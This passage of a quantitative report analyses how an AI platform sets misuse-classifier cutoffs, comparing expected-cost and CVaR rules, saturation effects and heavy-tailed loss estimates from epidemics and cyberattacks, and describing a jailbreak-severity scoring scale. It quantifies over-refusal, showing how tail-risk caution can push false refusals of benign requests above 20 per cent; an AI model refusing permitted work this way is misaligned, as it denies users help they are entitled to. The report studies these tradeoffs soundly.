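| Chance of a catastrophe in a year | 1 in 39,000 | 1 in 1.5 million |
| Cost of false refusals | $0.43 million | $2.13 million |
| Expected cost of misses | $0.26 million | $0.007 million |
| Expected loss | $0.69 million | $2.1 million |
| CVaR | $26 million | $2.8 million |

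The CVaR rule adds about 1.7 million false refusals a year and cuts the expected cost of misses by about $250,000, so the platform spends nearly $7 for each dollar of expected harm it prevents. This amounts to $68 billion for each catastrophe averted, although a catastrophe costs $10 billion. For the last few exchanges the rule blocks, the platform spends close to $1 trillion per catastrophe averted.

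Whether this is worthwhile depends mostly on how much the platform trusts its estimate of the chance of a catastrophe. If the estimate is right, the lower cutoff costs the platform about $1.4 million a year on average. If the true chance at every cutoff is 100 times higher, the lower cutoff saves about $23 million a year. The two cutoffs have the same expected loss if the true chance is 6.8 times the estimate.

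### How far the cutoff moves

At the expected-cost cutoff, a slight increase in τ saves as much on false refusals as it adds in expected harm. With the two bell curves, this condition is

Nc · φ(τ) = λD · φ(τ − 5),

where φ is the standard bell curve. Its height at τ is proportional to exp(−τ²/2), so the ratio of the two heights is

φ(τ − 5) / φ(τ) = exp(5τ − 12.5).

Setting this equal to Nc/(λD) and taking logarithms gives

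τ = [12.5 + ln(Nc / (λD))] / 5.

In the example, Nc is $10 million and λD is $500 million. The ratio is 0.02, its logarithm is −3.91, and the cutoff is 1.72. To get the CVaR cutoff, replace D with D/(1 − α). This subtracts

ln(1/(1 − α)) / 5

from the cutoff, which is 0.92 at α = 0.99. The shift does not depend on the traffic, the costs or the frequency of attacks. It depends only on α and on how far apart the two bell curves are.

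Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki derive the cutoff for any separation d between two such curves, and d replaces the 5 in the shift. A weaker classifier has a smaller d, so it needs a larger shift. The shift also matters more for a weaker classifier, because its cutoff is already in the middle of the benign traffic. The next table changes only the separation in the example.

| Separation | AUROC | False-refusal rate, expected-cost rule | False-refusal rate, CVaR rule |
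|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.983 | 42% | 91% |
| 4 | 0.998 | 15% | 55% |
| 5 | 0.9998 | 4.3% | 21% |
| 6 | 0.99999 | 0.9% | 5.7% |

With a separation of 3, the classifier has an AUROC that many developers would consider good, yet the CVaR rule refuses almost all requests. Raising the separation from 5 to 6 almost offsets the hundredfold multiplier. The CVaR rule then refuses 5.7 per cent of benign requests, compared with 4.3 per cent for the expected-cost rule at a separation of 5. A platform with money to spend on caution may therefore gain more from improving its classifier than from lowering its cutoff.

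The exact figures depend on the bell curves staying accurate far out in their tails, where a platform has almost no data. For example, a miss rate of 0.0013 per cent means one miss in about 76,000 attacks.

### A premium on rarity

The multiplier depends on how rare a loss is, not how large. Suppose a $1 million fraud gets past the classifier about once in 200 years. At α = 0.99, the CVaR rule multiplies its cost by 100, so the platform should be willing to pay $100 million to prevent one. Now suppose frauds of the same size succeed a thousand times a year. Because their yearly total is fairly predictable, preventing one is worth only about $1.04 million. The platform could easily absorb either loss, so it is hard to justify paying so much more to prevent the rare one.

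The multiplier is easier to justify when the platform could not survive the rare loss, or when nobody can estimate the loss's probability well. But a platform can deal with the first problem by including the cost of its own collapse in D. The rule depends on α and D only through D/(1 − α), so a $10 billion catastrophe at α = 0.99 gives the same cutoff as a $1 trillion catastrophe under the expected-cost rule, and nobody could tell from the cutoff alone which rule was used.

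If catastrophes of one known size are the only losses in the tail, a tail measure adds only a multiplier to a good estimate of D. Keeping that multiplier separate lets the people who estimate D give an honest figure and leave the caution to whoever sets α. Otherwise, each team may pad its own estimates. Suppose that, to be safe, one team sets λ ten times too high and another does the same with D, and the platform then applies α = 0.99. The combined multiplier is 10,000, and the false-refusal rate in the worked example reaches 55 per cent.

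### Saturation

The formula for CVaR assumed that the chance of a catastrophe was below 1 − α. If it is higher, a catastrophe occurs in every year of the tail, and CVaR is

NcF(τ) + D.

CVaR no longer depends on the miss rate, a state this report calls saturation. This is a case of Rockafellar and Uryasev's result that CVaR equals the largest loss once that loss has a probability above 1 − α. In the worked example, saturation begins when the miss rate exceeds 20 per cent, at a cutoff of about 4.16.

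| Cutoff | Chance of a catastrophe in a year | Expected loss | CVaR at α = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.11% | $11 million | $1.1 billion |
| 4 | 0.79% | $79 million | $7.9 billion |
| 5 | 2.5% | $250 million | $10 billion |
| Never blocks | 5% | $500 million | $10 billion |

Lowering the cutoff from "never" to 5 halves the chance of a catastrophe and saves $250 million a year on average, but CVaR stays at $10 billion, plus about $3 for the few extra false refusals. A search that starts at a cutoff of 5 and moves in whichever direction lowers CVaR will therefore raise the cutoff until the classifier never acts. Turning the classifier off is a local optimum, meaning that no small change improves on it, even though a cutoff of 0.80 is thousands of times better.

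In other cases the lax optimum is best overall. Suppose a weaker classifier, with a separation of 3, screens for a kind of fraud that costs $1.5 million. Each year there is an even chance of one attempt, and the traffic and the cost of a false refusal are unchanged.

| Rule | Cutoff | False-refusal rate | Chance of a loss in a year | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 2.36 | 0.9% | 13% | $0.29 million |
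| CVaR, α = 0.9 | 1.60 | 5.5% | 4% | $0.61 million |
| CVaR, α = 0.99 | Never blocks | 0% | 50% | $0.75 million |

At α = 0.99, the classifier can lower CVaR only if it brings the chance of a loss below 1 per cent. That requires refusing at least 17 per cent of benign requests, which costs $1.7 million, more than the fraud would. If the platform refuses fewer, every year in the worst 1 per cent still contains a fraud and the refusals only add to the cost, so CVaR is lowest when the platform refuses nobody. A platform that raised α from 0.9 to 0.99 to be more careful would therefore end up switching its classifier off.

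Saturation is complete only because we assume at most one catastrophe a year. If several could happen in the same year, fewer misses would lower CVaR a little even after saturation, because the worst years would contain two catastrophes. But the multiplier would still drop abruptly from 100 to about 1 where saturation begins.

A platform can avoid the problem by checking that λm(τ) is well below 1 − α at the cutoff it chooses, and by lowering α if it isn't. It can also minimise a weighted average of expected loss and CVaR. With 90 per cent of the weight on expected loss and 10 per cent on CVaR at α = 0.99, the best cutoff in the fraud example is 2.40, close to the expected-cost cutoff, because the expected-loss term still counts every miss prevented.

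### Why the problem is no longer convex

In the annual model, the cutoff determines the probability of a catastrophe, but the convexity of Rockafellar and Uryasev's method depends on fixed probabilities. *A Successive Refinement for Solving Stochastic Programs with Decision-Dependent Random Capacities* (2024) uses the term "stochastic programming with endogenous probabilities" for problems like this, in which decisions directly alter the distribution of outcomes.

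If the model instead drew the attacker's score at random before applying the cutoff, the probabilities would no longer depend on the cutoff. But the loss would then jump from zero to $10 billion as the cutoff passed that score, so the problem still wouldn't be convex.

This matters a good deal in large problems. *Bi-Parameterized Two-Stage Stochastic Min-Max and Min-Min Mixed Integer Programs* (2025) considers CVaR with probabilities that depend on the decision, and finds that a standard way of splitting up the problem leaves nonconvex pieces that can take a lot of computation to solve. Nonconvexity hardly matters for a single cutoff, because a grid search over the whole range cannot get stuck at the lax optimum.

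Setting several cutoffs is harder than setting one, because a thousand candidates for each of three areas of misuse make a billion combinations. But if the combined chance of a catastrophe in all the areas is below 1 − α, CVaR is the sum of a separate term for each area, and the platform can set each cutoff separately. If the combined chance is higher, the tail can't include every catastrophe, so how much one area adds to CVaR depends on the others and the platform has to set the cutoffs together.

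### Exchange, account or year

So far each outcome has been a year. CVaR could also average over the worst 1 per cent of exchanges or the worst 1 per cent of accounts, and the choice can change the cutoff completely. The expected-cost rule doesn't have this problem, because the average cost per year is the average cost per exchange multiplied by the number of exchanges.

The first case measures loss per exchange, using the numbers from the worked example. At the expected-cost cutoff of 1.72, 4.3 per cent of exchanges are false refusals and almost none are misses. If α is 0.9, the tail is the worst 10 per cent of exchanges, which includes all of these errors. CVaR is then ten times the expected loss per exchange, and the best cutoff is still 1.72. Zhai and colleagues found that CVaR and the average loss agree in the same way for classifiers whose errors all carry the same loss.

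At α = 0.99, CVaR is the average loss over the worst 1 per cent of exchanges. When false refusals exceed 1 per cent of exchanges, an additional one leaves CVaR unchanged, while each miss prevented still lowers it. This is saturation again, but now CVaR leaves out further harm to users from false refusals. CVaR per exchange is $3.57 at a cutoff of 1.72 and $1.07 at 0.80, and it reaches its minimum of $1 when the platform blocks everything.

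Suppose there are 100,000 accounts, each making 100 requests a year. At α = 0.99, the worst 1 per cent of accounts are mostly users who, by chance, had more requests falsely refused than others, with a tiny chance that the group includes a catastrophic attacker. If false refusals occur at random, the best cutoff is about 0.83.

| Unit | Cutoff at α = 0.99 | False-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange | Blocks everything | 100% |
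| Account | 0.83 | 20% |
| Year | 0.80 | 21% |

In practice, false refusals are spread unevenly across users. A biologist may run into them every day while a poet never does. If all losses from false refusals and misses fell on fewer than 1 per cent of accounts, CVaR would multiply both kinds of loss by 100. The multipliers would cancel, leaving the platform with the expected-cost rule. An account-level measure is therefore useful for keeping a small group of users from bearing most of the burden, but it is a poor way to make a platform more careful about catastrophes.

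A year is a natural unit for catastrophic losses because companies report results and renew insurance annually, but it is still a convention. Using a decade multiplies both costs by ten and leaves the cutoff at 0.80, but saturation begins at a miss rate of about 2 per cent instead of 20. Liability insurers often use two units at once. For example, the contract that Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki test limits payments to $1 million for each claim and $3 million for the whole policy period.

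The effect of a risk reduction on CVaR also depends on whether areas of misuse are measured separately or together. Suppose a company has ten areas, each with a 0.2 per cent chance of a $10 billion catastrophe in a year. Measured separately at α = 0.99, each area has a CVaR of $2 billion from misses, and halving its risk reduces that to $1 billion. Measured together, the areas have about a 2 per cent chance of a catastrophe, which exceeds the 1 per cent tail, so the company's CVaR is saturated. Halving the risk in one area still cuts expected losses by $10 million a year, but the company's CVaR does not change.

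### Moving the flag and block cutoffs together

A platform that reviews some exchanges has two cutoffs, one for flagging and a higher one for blocking. Both come from comparing the cost of an action with the expected harm, so the multiplier applies to both. Unless reviews are almost perfect, replacing D with D/(1 − α) lowers both cutoffs by a factor of about 100 at α = 0.99. In the earlier example with a $5 false refusal and a $1 review, the flagging cutoff falls from 2 in a million to 0.02 in a million, and the blocking cutoff falls from 8 in a million to 0.08 in a million.

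Changing only the blocking cutoff would be a mistake. It would drop to 0.08 in a million while flagging still began at 2 in a million, so the platform would block every exchange risky enough to flag and never review anything. It would refuse some users whom a review could have cleared, and it would let through exchanges between 0.02 and 0.08 in a million that should be reviewed. The test of whether reviews are worth having barely changes, because it hardly depends on the size of the catastrophe.

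The number of reviews does change. Suppose that, in the example with ten million requests, a stronger model can review an exchange for 20 cents and prevent half the harm.

| | Flags above | Blocks above | Reviews a year | False refusals a year, without review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected-cost rule | 1.53 | 1.81 | 275,000 | 350,000 |
| CVaR rule, α = 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 835,000 | 1.86 million |

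The gap between the two cutoffs is 0.28 under both rules, but the lower band covers scores that are more common in benign traffic, so it contains three times as many exchanges. An automated reviewer can probably handle the extra volume, but a team of people may not, and a platform that cannot triple its reviewers has to narrow the band.

### Who should choose α, and on what grounds

In their first paper on the method, Rockafellar and Uryasev list 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99 as the levels commonly used in finance. These are reasonable for a bank with years of daily losses to study, but they have no special meaning for an event that may happen once in tens of thousands of years. In the worked example, the three levels lead to quite different services.

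| α | Multiplier | Cutoff | False-refusal rate | Chance of a catastrophe in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected-cost rule | 1 | 1.72 | 4.3% | 1 in 39,000 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 1.26 | 10% | 1 in 220,000 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 1.12 | 13% | 1 in 385,000 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.80 | 21% | 1 in 1.5 million |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.34 | 37% | 1 in 13 million |

Each extra nine lowers the cutoff by 0.46, and nothing in the mathematics says where to stop.

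One defensible way to choose α is to ask how wrong the estimated chance of a catastrophe could be. CVaR at α = 0.99 protects against an estimate that is up to 100 times too low, but it sets the cutoff as if the worst of those errors were certain. Suppose a platform thinks its estimate has a 90 per cent chance of being right and a 10 per cent chance of being 100 times too low. On average, the true figure is then 10.9 times the estimate, so the cutoff with the lowest expected loss is the one that CVaR gives at α = 0.91. To justify 0.99 on these grounds, the platform would have to be almost sure that it had underestimated the risk a hundredfold, and it should then correct the estimate instead.

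Another way to choose the confidence level α is to start from a limit on the annual chance of a catastrophe. If society will accept no more than one in a million, the miss rate in the example must be at most 0.002 per cent. This requires a cutoff of 0.89, which produces a false-refusal rate of about 19 per cent. CVaR gives the same cutoff at α = 0.984. The limit is much easier to debate in public than α, but once it is known, the platform can set the cutoff directly and doesn't need α.

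AI companies have mostly not stated such limits. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), they usually decide what risk is acceptable using capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model needs particular safeguards. These thresholds stand in for risk without giving the likelihood or severity of harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's framework 4 per cent for setting a risk tolerance. The company promised to bring risks to an "acceptable" level, and the evaluation objected that the word was vague and left to the company's discretion. It recommended stating the most risk the company would accept in each area, preferably as probabilities and amounts of damage, which a cutoff model also needs.

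*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) argues that regulators should in principle set the risk tolerance through democratically legitimate processes, as they do in other high-risk industries. Until they do, developers should set and document their own, consult the public, and justify any large departure from the norms of those industries, for instance with a cost-benefit analysis. This approach suits α, because how much extra weight to put on a catastrophe is a judgement about other people's safety, and the company has an interest in keeping paying customers happy. The company is still best placed to estimate F(τ) and m(τ), since it knows its traffic and its classifier better than any regulator. Regulators have biases too, because the public is likely to blame them for a disaster but not for millions of unanswered questions about biology. Publishing the false-refusal rate for each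 α, as in the table above, would at least make the regulator accountable for false refusals as well as disasters.

The same framework proposes that tolerances should eventually be stated as probability multiplied by severity, which is an expected loss. For rare catastrophes, a regulator who has set a limit on expected loss has already made most of the decision that α was supposed to express. Outside saturation, for example, limiting the CVaR of misses to $100 million at α = 0.99 is the same as limiting their expected cost to $1 million a year.

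## Estimating how large the rare losses are

The worked example assumed that every catastrophe costs $10 billion. Losses from actual disasters vary widely, so treating D as a random amount is more realistic. For a rare catastrophe, the cutoff then depends on the average of D. If very large losses are common enough, that average is infinite.

### Power-law losses

A power law is a common model for losses with no typical size. It gives the probability that a loss X exceeds some amount x as

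P(X > x) = (x₀/x)^a,

where x₀ is the smallest possible loss and a is the tail index. A smaller a means a heavier tail. When a is 2, a loss ten times as large is 100 times as rare. When a is 1, it is only ten times as rare.

Power laws have the same shape at every scale. Among losses above some level v, the share that exceed x is (v/x)^a, which is the original formula with v in place of x₀. The average of these losses is v plus the area under that curve beyond v, or v + v/(a − 1). Setting v equal to VaR gives

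CVaR = VaR × a/(a − 1).

CVaR is therefore twice VaR when a is 2, three times VaR when a is 1.5 and 11 times VaR when a is 1.1. When a is 1 or less, the area under the curve is infinite, and so is CVaR.

### Why only the average affects the cutoff

If the yearly chance of a catastrophe, λm(τ), is below 1 − α, every catastrophic year falls in the tail, whatever the size of the loss. The formula from the annual loss model then holds with the average severity, E[D], in place of D:

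CVaR = NcF(τ) + λm(τ)E[D] / (1 − α).

The shape of the severity distribution makes no difference here, as in the earlier comparison of $1 million misses with rare $1 billion misses at α = 0.99.

The shape of the severity distribution matters when catastrophes are more common than 1 − α. If they all cost the same, CVaR is saturated at that cost. If severity follows a power law with a above 1, the tail holds only the largest catastrophes, which contribute to CVaR in proportion to m(τ)^(1/a). In the worked example, with a = 1.5 and the same average severity of $10 billion, lowering the cutoff from "never blocks" to 5 halves the miss rate and cuts CVaR from about $29 billion to $18 billion. With a fixed severity, CVaR stayed at $10 billion. Random severity therefore removes the false optimum at which the platform switches its classifier off.

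### When the average is infinite

If a is 1 or less and losses have no upper limit, CVaR is infinite at every cutoff that lets any attack through, so only blocking everything makes it finite.

Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, argue that infinite-mean models often fit the data better than the alternatives, even though no loss can exceed all the wealth in the world. Under such a model, the average of the observed losses doesn't settle down as more data arrive. It keeps rising, because sooner or later a new loss outweighs all the earlier ones. One can always cap the losses, but Chen and Wang warn that the results may then vary with the cap or mislead.

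The next table shows how much the cap matters. The smallest catastrophe costs $1 billion, and any loss above the cap counts as equal to the cap.

| Tail index | Average, cap of $1 trillion | Average, cap of $100 trillion | Average, no cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $2.0 billion | $2.0 billion | $2 billion |
| 1.5 | $2.9 billion | $3.0 billion | $3 billion |
| 1.1 | $6.0 billion | $7.8 billion | $11 billion |
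| 1 | $7.9 billion | $12.5 billion | Infinite |
| 0.7 | $24 billion | $103 billion | Infinite |
| 0.5 | $62 billion | $631 billion | Infinite |

When a is 1.5 or more, the cap hardly affects the average, but when a is 0.5, raising the cap from $1 trillion to $100 trillion raises the average about tenfold. If losses above the cap are treated as impossible, instead of being counted as equal to it, both averages in the last row fall by half.

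In the worked example, a tenfold rise in average severity lowers the cutoff by 0.46, the same as raising α from 0.99 to 0.999. With a = 0.5 and α = 0.99, the false-refusal rate is 33 per cent if the worst possible misuse of an AI model is assumed to cost $1 trillion, and 51 per cent if it is assumed to cost $100 trillion. Hardly anyone has a firm opinion on which figure is right, but nearly a fifth of benign requests would be accepted under the lower one and refused under the higher one.

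The cutoff depends on the logarithm of the average, which limits the damage from a wrong estimate. If a platform using the expected-cost rule assumes an average of $10 billion when the true figure is $100 billion, its expected loss is about twice the minimum. If it assumes $100 billion when the true figure is $10 billion, its expected loss is about 60 per cent above the minimum. If it underestimates the average a hundredfold, its expected loss is more than nine times the minimum. The expected-cost rule alone is therefore enough reason to lean towards the higher of two plausible estimates.

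Using a different risk measure doesn't help much. VaR is finite for any tail index, but at α = 0.99 it leaves out any catastrophe with less than a 1 per cent chance. Chen and Wang also mention Range Value-at-Risk, which averages VaR between two confidence levels. It is finite because it leaves out the worst outcomes, those beyond the higher level, which are the ones the platform is trying to prevent.

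The usual argument for pooling risks can also fail when the average loss is infinite. Suppose two areas of misuse have independent power-law losses with a = 0.5. At high confidence levels, the VaR of the combined loss is about twice the sum of the separate VaRs. Chen and Wang describe results showing that, for some losses of this kind, firms gain nothing by sharing them. Insurers might not want to take on the losses of a platform with such a tail.

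### Estimating CVaR from a sample of losses

The simplest estimate of CVaR is the average of the largest fraction 1 − α of the observed losses. At α = 0.998, this average uses only 100 of 50,000 observed losses, and one enormous loss can dominate it.

The peaks-over-threshold method uses more of the data. The analyst picks a threshold u below VaR, fits a curve to the amounts by which losses exceed u, and extends the curve beyond the largest observation. A theorem justifies the choice of curve. For nearly all distributions in common use, excesses over a high enough threshold approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution. It has a scale σ and a shape ξ, which equals 1/a when the tail is a power law. CVaR is then approximately

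u + σ/(1 − ξ) × [1 + (s^ξ − 1)/ξ], where s = P(X > u)/(1 − α).

Suppose 10 per cent of losses exceed $10 million, and the excesses have σ = $6.7 million and ξ = 0.67. At α = 0.998, s is 50 and CVaR is about $407 million. If the tail index is 1.25 instead of 1.5, ξ is 0.8, σ is $8 million and CVaR is about $1.14 billion. Telling these two cases apart takes a lot of data. The standard error of ξ is roughly (1 + ξ)/√k, where k is the number of losses above the threshold. With 100 such losses it is 0.17, more than the 0.13 difference between the two values of ξ.

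Raising the threshold makes the curve fit better but leaves fewer losses to estimate it from. *Bias-Corrected Peaks-Over-Threshold Estimation of the CVaR* (Troop, Godin and Yu, 2021) estimates the error that a low threshold causes and subtracts it. The paper tests this correction on simulated losses from 15 heavy-tailed distributions, with samples of 5,000 to 50,000 and α = 0.998. The corrected method had a smaller typical error than both the plain peaks-over-threshold method and the sample average, except in a few cases with 5,000 losses.

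They also tested a formula for a 95 per cent confidence interval. With 50,000 losses, the interval contained the true CVaR close to 95 per cent of the time for most of the distributions, but only 73 per cent of the time for the worst one. The conditions were favourable, since the losses in each test were independent and came from the same distribution. The method also assumes that a is above 1, so it can't be used to measure how bad an infinite-mean tail is.

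### Guarantees under heavy tails

Another approach is to make the average less sensitive to extreme observations. The median-of-means method splits the data into groups, averages each group and takes the median of those averages, so one huge loss can distort only its own group's average. Holland and Haress (2020), in *Learning with CVaR-based feedback under potentially heavy tails*, prove error bounds for CVaR estimates built on this and similar methods. They assume the losses have finite variance, which for a power law requires a tail index above 2.

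Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk*, need much less. They assume that the average of X^(1+b) is finite for some b between 0 and 1, which for a power law means that a is above 1 + b. If someone chooses the decision with the lowest CVaR in a sample of n losses, its true CVaR exceeds the best achievable by an amount that shrinks roughly in proportion to

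n^(−b/(1+b)) / (1 − α).

They also prove that no method can improve on this rate without stronger assumptions. Halving the error takes four times as much data when b is 1, eight times as much when b is 0.5, and about 2,000 times as much when b is 0.1. The problem is already severe when a is 1.1, before it reaches the extreme case of an infinite average.

Mulumudi and colleagues also propose an estimator for data that someone may have corrupted. It caps each term in the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, averages the terms within groups, takes the median across groups, and then searches for the decision and the reserve ν that minimise the result. The search is impractical when a decision has many parts, but with a single cutoff it covers only two variables, the cutoff and ν. Capping the largest losses is a bigger problem for misuse, because it is safe only if one already knows roughly how heavy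 the tail is. Without that knowledge, the method may discard real catastrophes as bad data.

Their last result is a case in which one of two options has a strictly lower CVaR, yet changing a single observation can reverse the choice between them. The chance of drawing a sample this fragile falls slowly as the sample size n grows, not much faster than 1/√n for losses with a tail index of about 1.5. This proves that such cases exist, but the paper's main text has no experiments to show how common they are.

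The same thing could happen to a platform. If it has records of 20 comparable disasters with an average cost of $3 billion, and then one occurs that costs $1 trillion, the average jumps to about $50 billion. In the worked example at α = 0.99, that one event raises the best false-refusal rate from 15 to 32 per cent.

### Deaths in past epidemics

Nobody has a record of catastrophes caused by misuse of AI models, so an estimate of severity has to start from other disasters. For biological misuse, natural epidemics are the obvious comparison. In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, Cirillo and Taleb (2020) studied 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. They applied the peaks-over-threshold method to those that killed more than about 200,000, and estimated ξ at 1.62, equivalent to a tail index of about 0.62.

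To get a finite average, the epidemic study capped deaths at the world's population, which was 7.7 billion at the time. It transformed the data so that the cap moved to infinity, fitted the tail, and converted the result back. The average for epidemics above the threshold was 20.1 million deaths, compared with 13.9 million in the records. For all epidemics in the study, the average rose from 4.9 million to about 7 million. A plain average of past disasters can therefore be too low because the worst possible one hasn't happened yet.

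The estimate of ξ is 1.62 with a standard error of 0.52, so it is only about 1.2 standard errors above 1, and the average would be finite if ξ were below 1. Cirillo and Taleb randomly changed each death toll by up to 20 per cent, 10,000 times, and the resulting values of ξ consistently implied an infinite average. This addresses errors in the historical records, but not the uncertainty from having only 25 epidemics above the threshold. With about 70, an estimate of 1.62 would be two standard errors above 1.

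In *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, Corral (2020) fitted a lognormal distribution to the death tolls of the same 72 epidemics. In this distribution, the logarithm of the death toll follows a bell curve, and the average is always finite. The lognormal fitted well, and data Corral simulated from it showed the same patterns that Cirillo and Taleb had taken as signs of a power law. The estimated tail index also kept rising with the threshold, as it would for lognormal data.

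The disagreement matters less for the cutoff than it might seem, because a model with a finite average can need a cap almost as much as one without. Corral's fitted lognormal has an average of about 25 million deaths, more than three times Cirillo and Taleb's figure. More than half of that average comes from impossible epidemics that kill more people than were alive in 2020. Counting each of these as 7.7 billion deaths lowers the average to about 14 million.

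All these figures are for natural diseases, most of which spread before modern medicine. An attacker might choose or alter a pathogen to make a deliberate release far worse, but the release could also die out quickly. The data suggest that the range of losses is enormous, but they don't show where in that range an AI-assisted attack would fall.

### Losses from cyberattacks

There are more data on cyber losses, and most studies find very heavy tails. Chen and Wang cite tail index estimates of 0.6 to 0.7 for cyber losses and 0.65 for fraud detected in companies. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) gives estimates below 0.5 for some categories of cyber loss.

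As with epidemics, the tail index for cyber losses seems to depend on the size of the losses used to estimate it. According to *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events* (2022), 5 per cent of recorded losses exceed $10 million, 1.4 per cent exceed $100 million and 0.17 per cent exceed $1 billion. Losses above $100 million are therefore 3.6 times rarer than losses above $10 million, which implies a tail index of about 0.55. Losses above $1 billion are 8.2 times rarer than losses above $100 million, which implies an index of about 0.92. If the index keeps rising, the average loss may be finite. *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (2019) found something similar in the number of records that hackers stole, where a lognormal and a power law with an upper limit fitted the largest breaches equally well.

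The most relevant recent study, *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026), concerns cyber attacks and failures that hit many organisations at once. The researchers wanted to know how often to expect a disaster larger than any so far. An earlier researcher had listed only 24 cyber catastrophes in 30 years, too few to fit a curve, so Henderson's team used a language model to search insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 for smaller events with at least two victims. They found more than 150, and measured each by its number of victims because insurance limits and deductibles hide the full cost.

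A power law with a tail index of 0.74 fitted the victim counts, so an event ten times as large is only 5.5 times as rare. The largest event in the claims was the 2023 breach of the file-transfer program MOVEit. The next table uses the study's pessimistic assumption that an event of that size costs $2 billion. The last column divides each loss by the average number of years between events at least that large.

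| Size relative to MOVEit | Loss | Average years between events | Standard deviation | Loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2 billion | 4.2 | 2.9 | $0.5 billion |
| 10 | $20 billion | 28 | 40 | $0.7 billion |
| 100 | $200 billion | 206 | 621 | $1.0 billion |
| 1,000 | $2 trillion | 906 | 4,486 | $2.2 billion |

Henderson and colleagues find this reassuring, since insurers have survived natural disasters that cost $200 billion. That is reasonable for an insurer deciding whether it could pay for one such event. But a cutoff depends on the average loss, and the values in the last column rise with event size. If the power law continues, most of the expected loss comes from events larger than any on record, and the total expected loss depends on the cap.

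The power law may not continue at larger sizes. A lognormal and a power law that fades out at large sizes fitted the claims slightly, but not significantly, better. Victim counts are also an imperfect guide to cost. CrowdStrike's faulty software update in 2024 was the most expensive of the four catastrophes in the data, at $1.7 billion, but ranked third by victims. Henderson and colleagues add that the largest attacks may be self-limiting. During NotPetya, for example, companies that heard about the attack shut down their computers before it could reach them.

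Some models use lighter-tailed distributions. *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026), a model of the risk from software flaws, suggests drawing the loss per incident from a lognormal distribution fitted to published medians and 95th percentiles, but acknowledges that this understates the extreme tail. The lognormal may be good enough for a company's security budget, but a catastrophe would be among the 5% of losses above the 95th percentile.

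### Models of AI misuse

Researchers have begun to estimate the harm from AI misuse directly. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) breaks an attack into factors such as the number of attempts, the chance that each step succeeds and the damage from a successful attack. Analysts first estimate these factors for attackers who use little or no AI. Experts then judge how much a model with given benchmark scores would change these estimates. Monte Carlo simulation combines the results by repeatedly drawing random values.

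*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the method to cyberattacks and expresses the result as expected economic damage per year. It separates the ways AI could help attackers, including more attempts, a better chance of success, and the ability to attack larger and better-defended victims. The last would raise the severity of losses, so even complete records of past losses may be a poor guide to future ones.

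Expected annual damage is close to what a platform needs, because for rare catastrophes only the average severity enters the CVaR rule. The simulation also gives a range of results, but the range reflects how unsure the experts are about each factor, not how much damage varies from one attack to the next. If damage per attack has an infinite average, running the simulation longer won't make the simulated average converge. With a tail index of 0.74, drawing a hundred times as many attacks would typically raise the average about fivefold. The result would then depend on the largest loss the experts were willing to consider.

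California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, sets the threshold for a catastrophe at a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. This threshold could serve as x₀, the smallest catastrophe in the model. The law doesn't give a tail index or a cap, so an attack that kills 60 people is in the same category as one that kills 60 million.

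### Anthropic's scale for jailbreak severity

After Fable 5 returned to service in July 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale runs from CJS-0, which is informational, to CJS-4, which is critical. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic is developing it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Assessors score each jailbreak on four axes:

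- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. To get the top score, it must produce expert-level work or greatly speed up experts, with severe consequences if misused.
- Breadth is the number of different targets and tasks the technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
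- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. One that is already public gets full marks.

The sum of the scores determines the level, except that a jailbreak with no capability gain is always CJS-0. Assessors may raise the level, for instance if a fix would take a long time, but they may not lower it. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

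Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw then, when no other tool could, would have been serious. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak would be CJS-0. D should likewise count only added harm, so estimates of D go out of date as other tools improve.

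Exponential harm levels suit heavy-tailed losses, but "several times" as harmful is too vague to give even a rough loss distribution. Suppose each level contains a third as many jailbreaks as the one below it, and this pattern continues indefinitely. If each level is five times as harmful as the last, the tail index is ln 3/ln 5, or about 0.68, and the average harm is infinite. If each level is two and a half times as harmful, the index is about 1.2 and the average is finite.

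The score also mixes the size of the harm with its likelihood. Capability gain and breadth mostly concern how much damage an attacker could do, whereas ease of weaponisation and discoverability concern how soon and how often someone will try. A highly damaging technique that only a specialist could find may therefore get the same total as a milder one that anyone can copy from the internet. That is reasonable for deciding which jailbreak to fix first, but the annual loss model already counts the frequency of attacks in λ, so a platform that used the CJS level as D would count it twice. Basing D on capability gain and breadth alone would be better.

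The rule that assessors can only raise a level makes sense for an emergency, when underrating a jailbreak is the worse mistake, but it would bias an average upwards. The top level has the opposite problem because it has no upper limit. A jailbreak that could cost $10 billion and one that could cost $10 trillion might both be CJS-4, but they need very different cutoffs. To turn the levels into a loss distribution, a platform would have to assign each level a range of dollar losses, including a cap for CJS-4.

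## Estimating how often attacks are missed

The miss rate m(τ) is much harder to measure than the false-refusal rate, because a platform has to estimate it from attacks it has collected or paid testers to write. In the worked example, the expected-cost cutoff misses 0.05 per cent of attacks and the CVaR cutoff misses 0.0013 per cent. Rates this low are very hard to confirm by testing.

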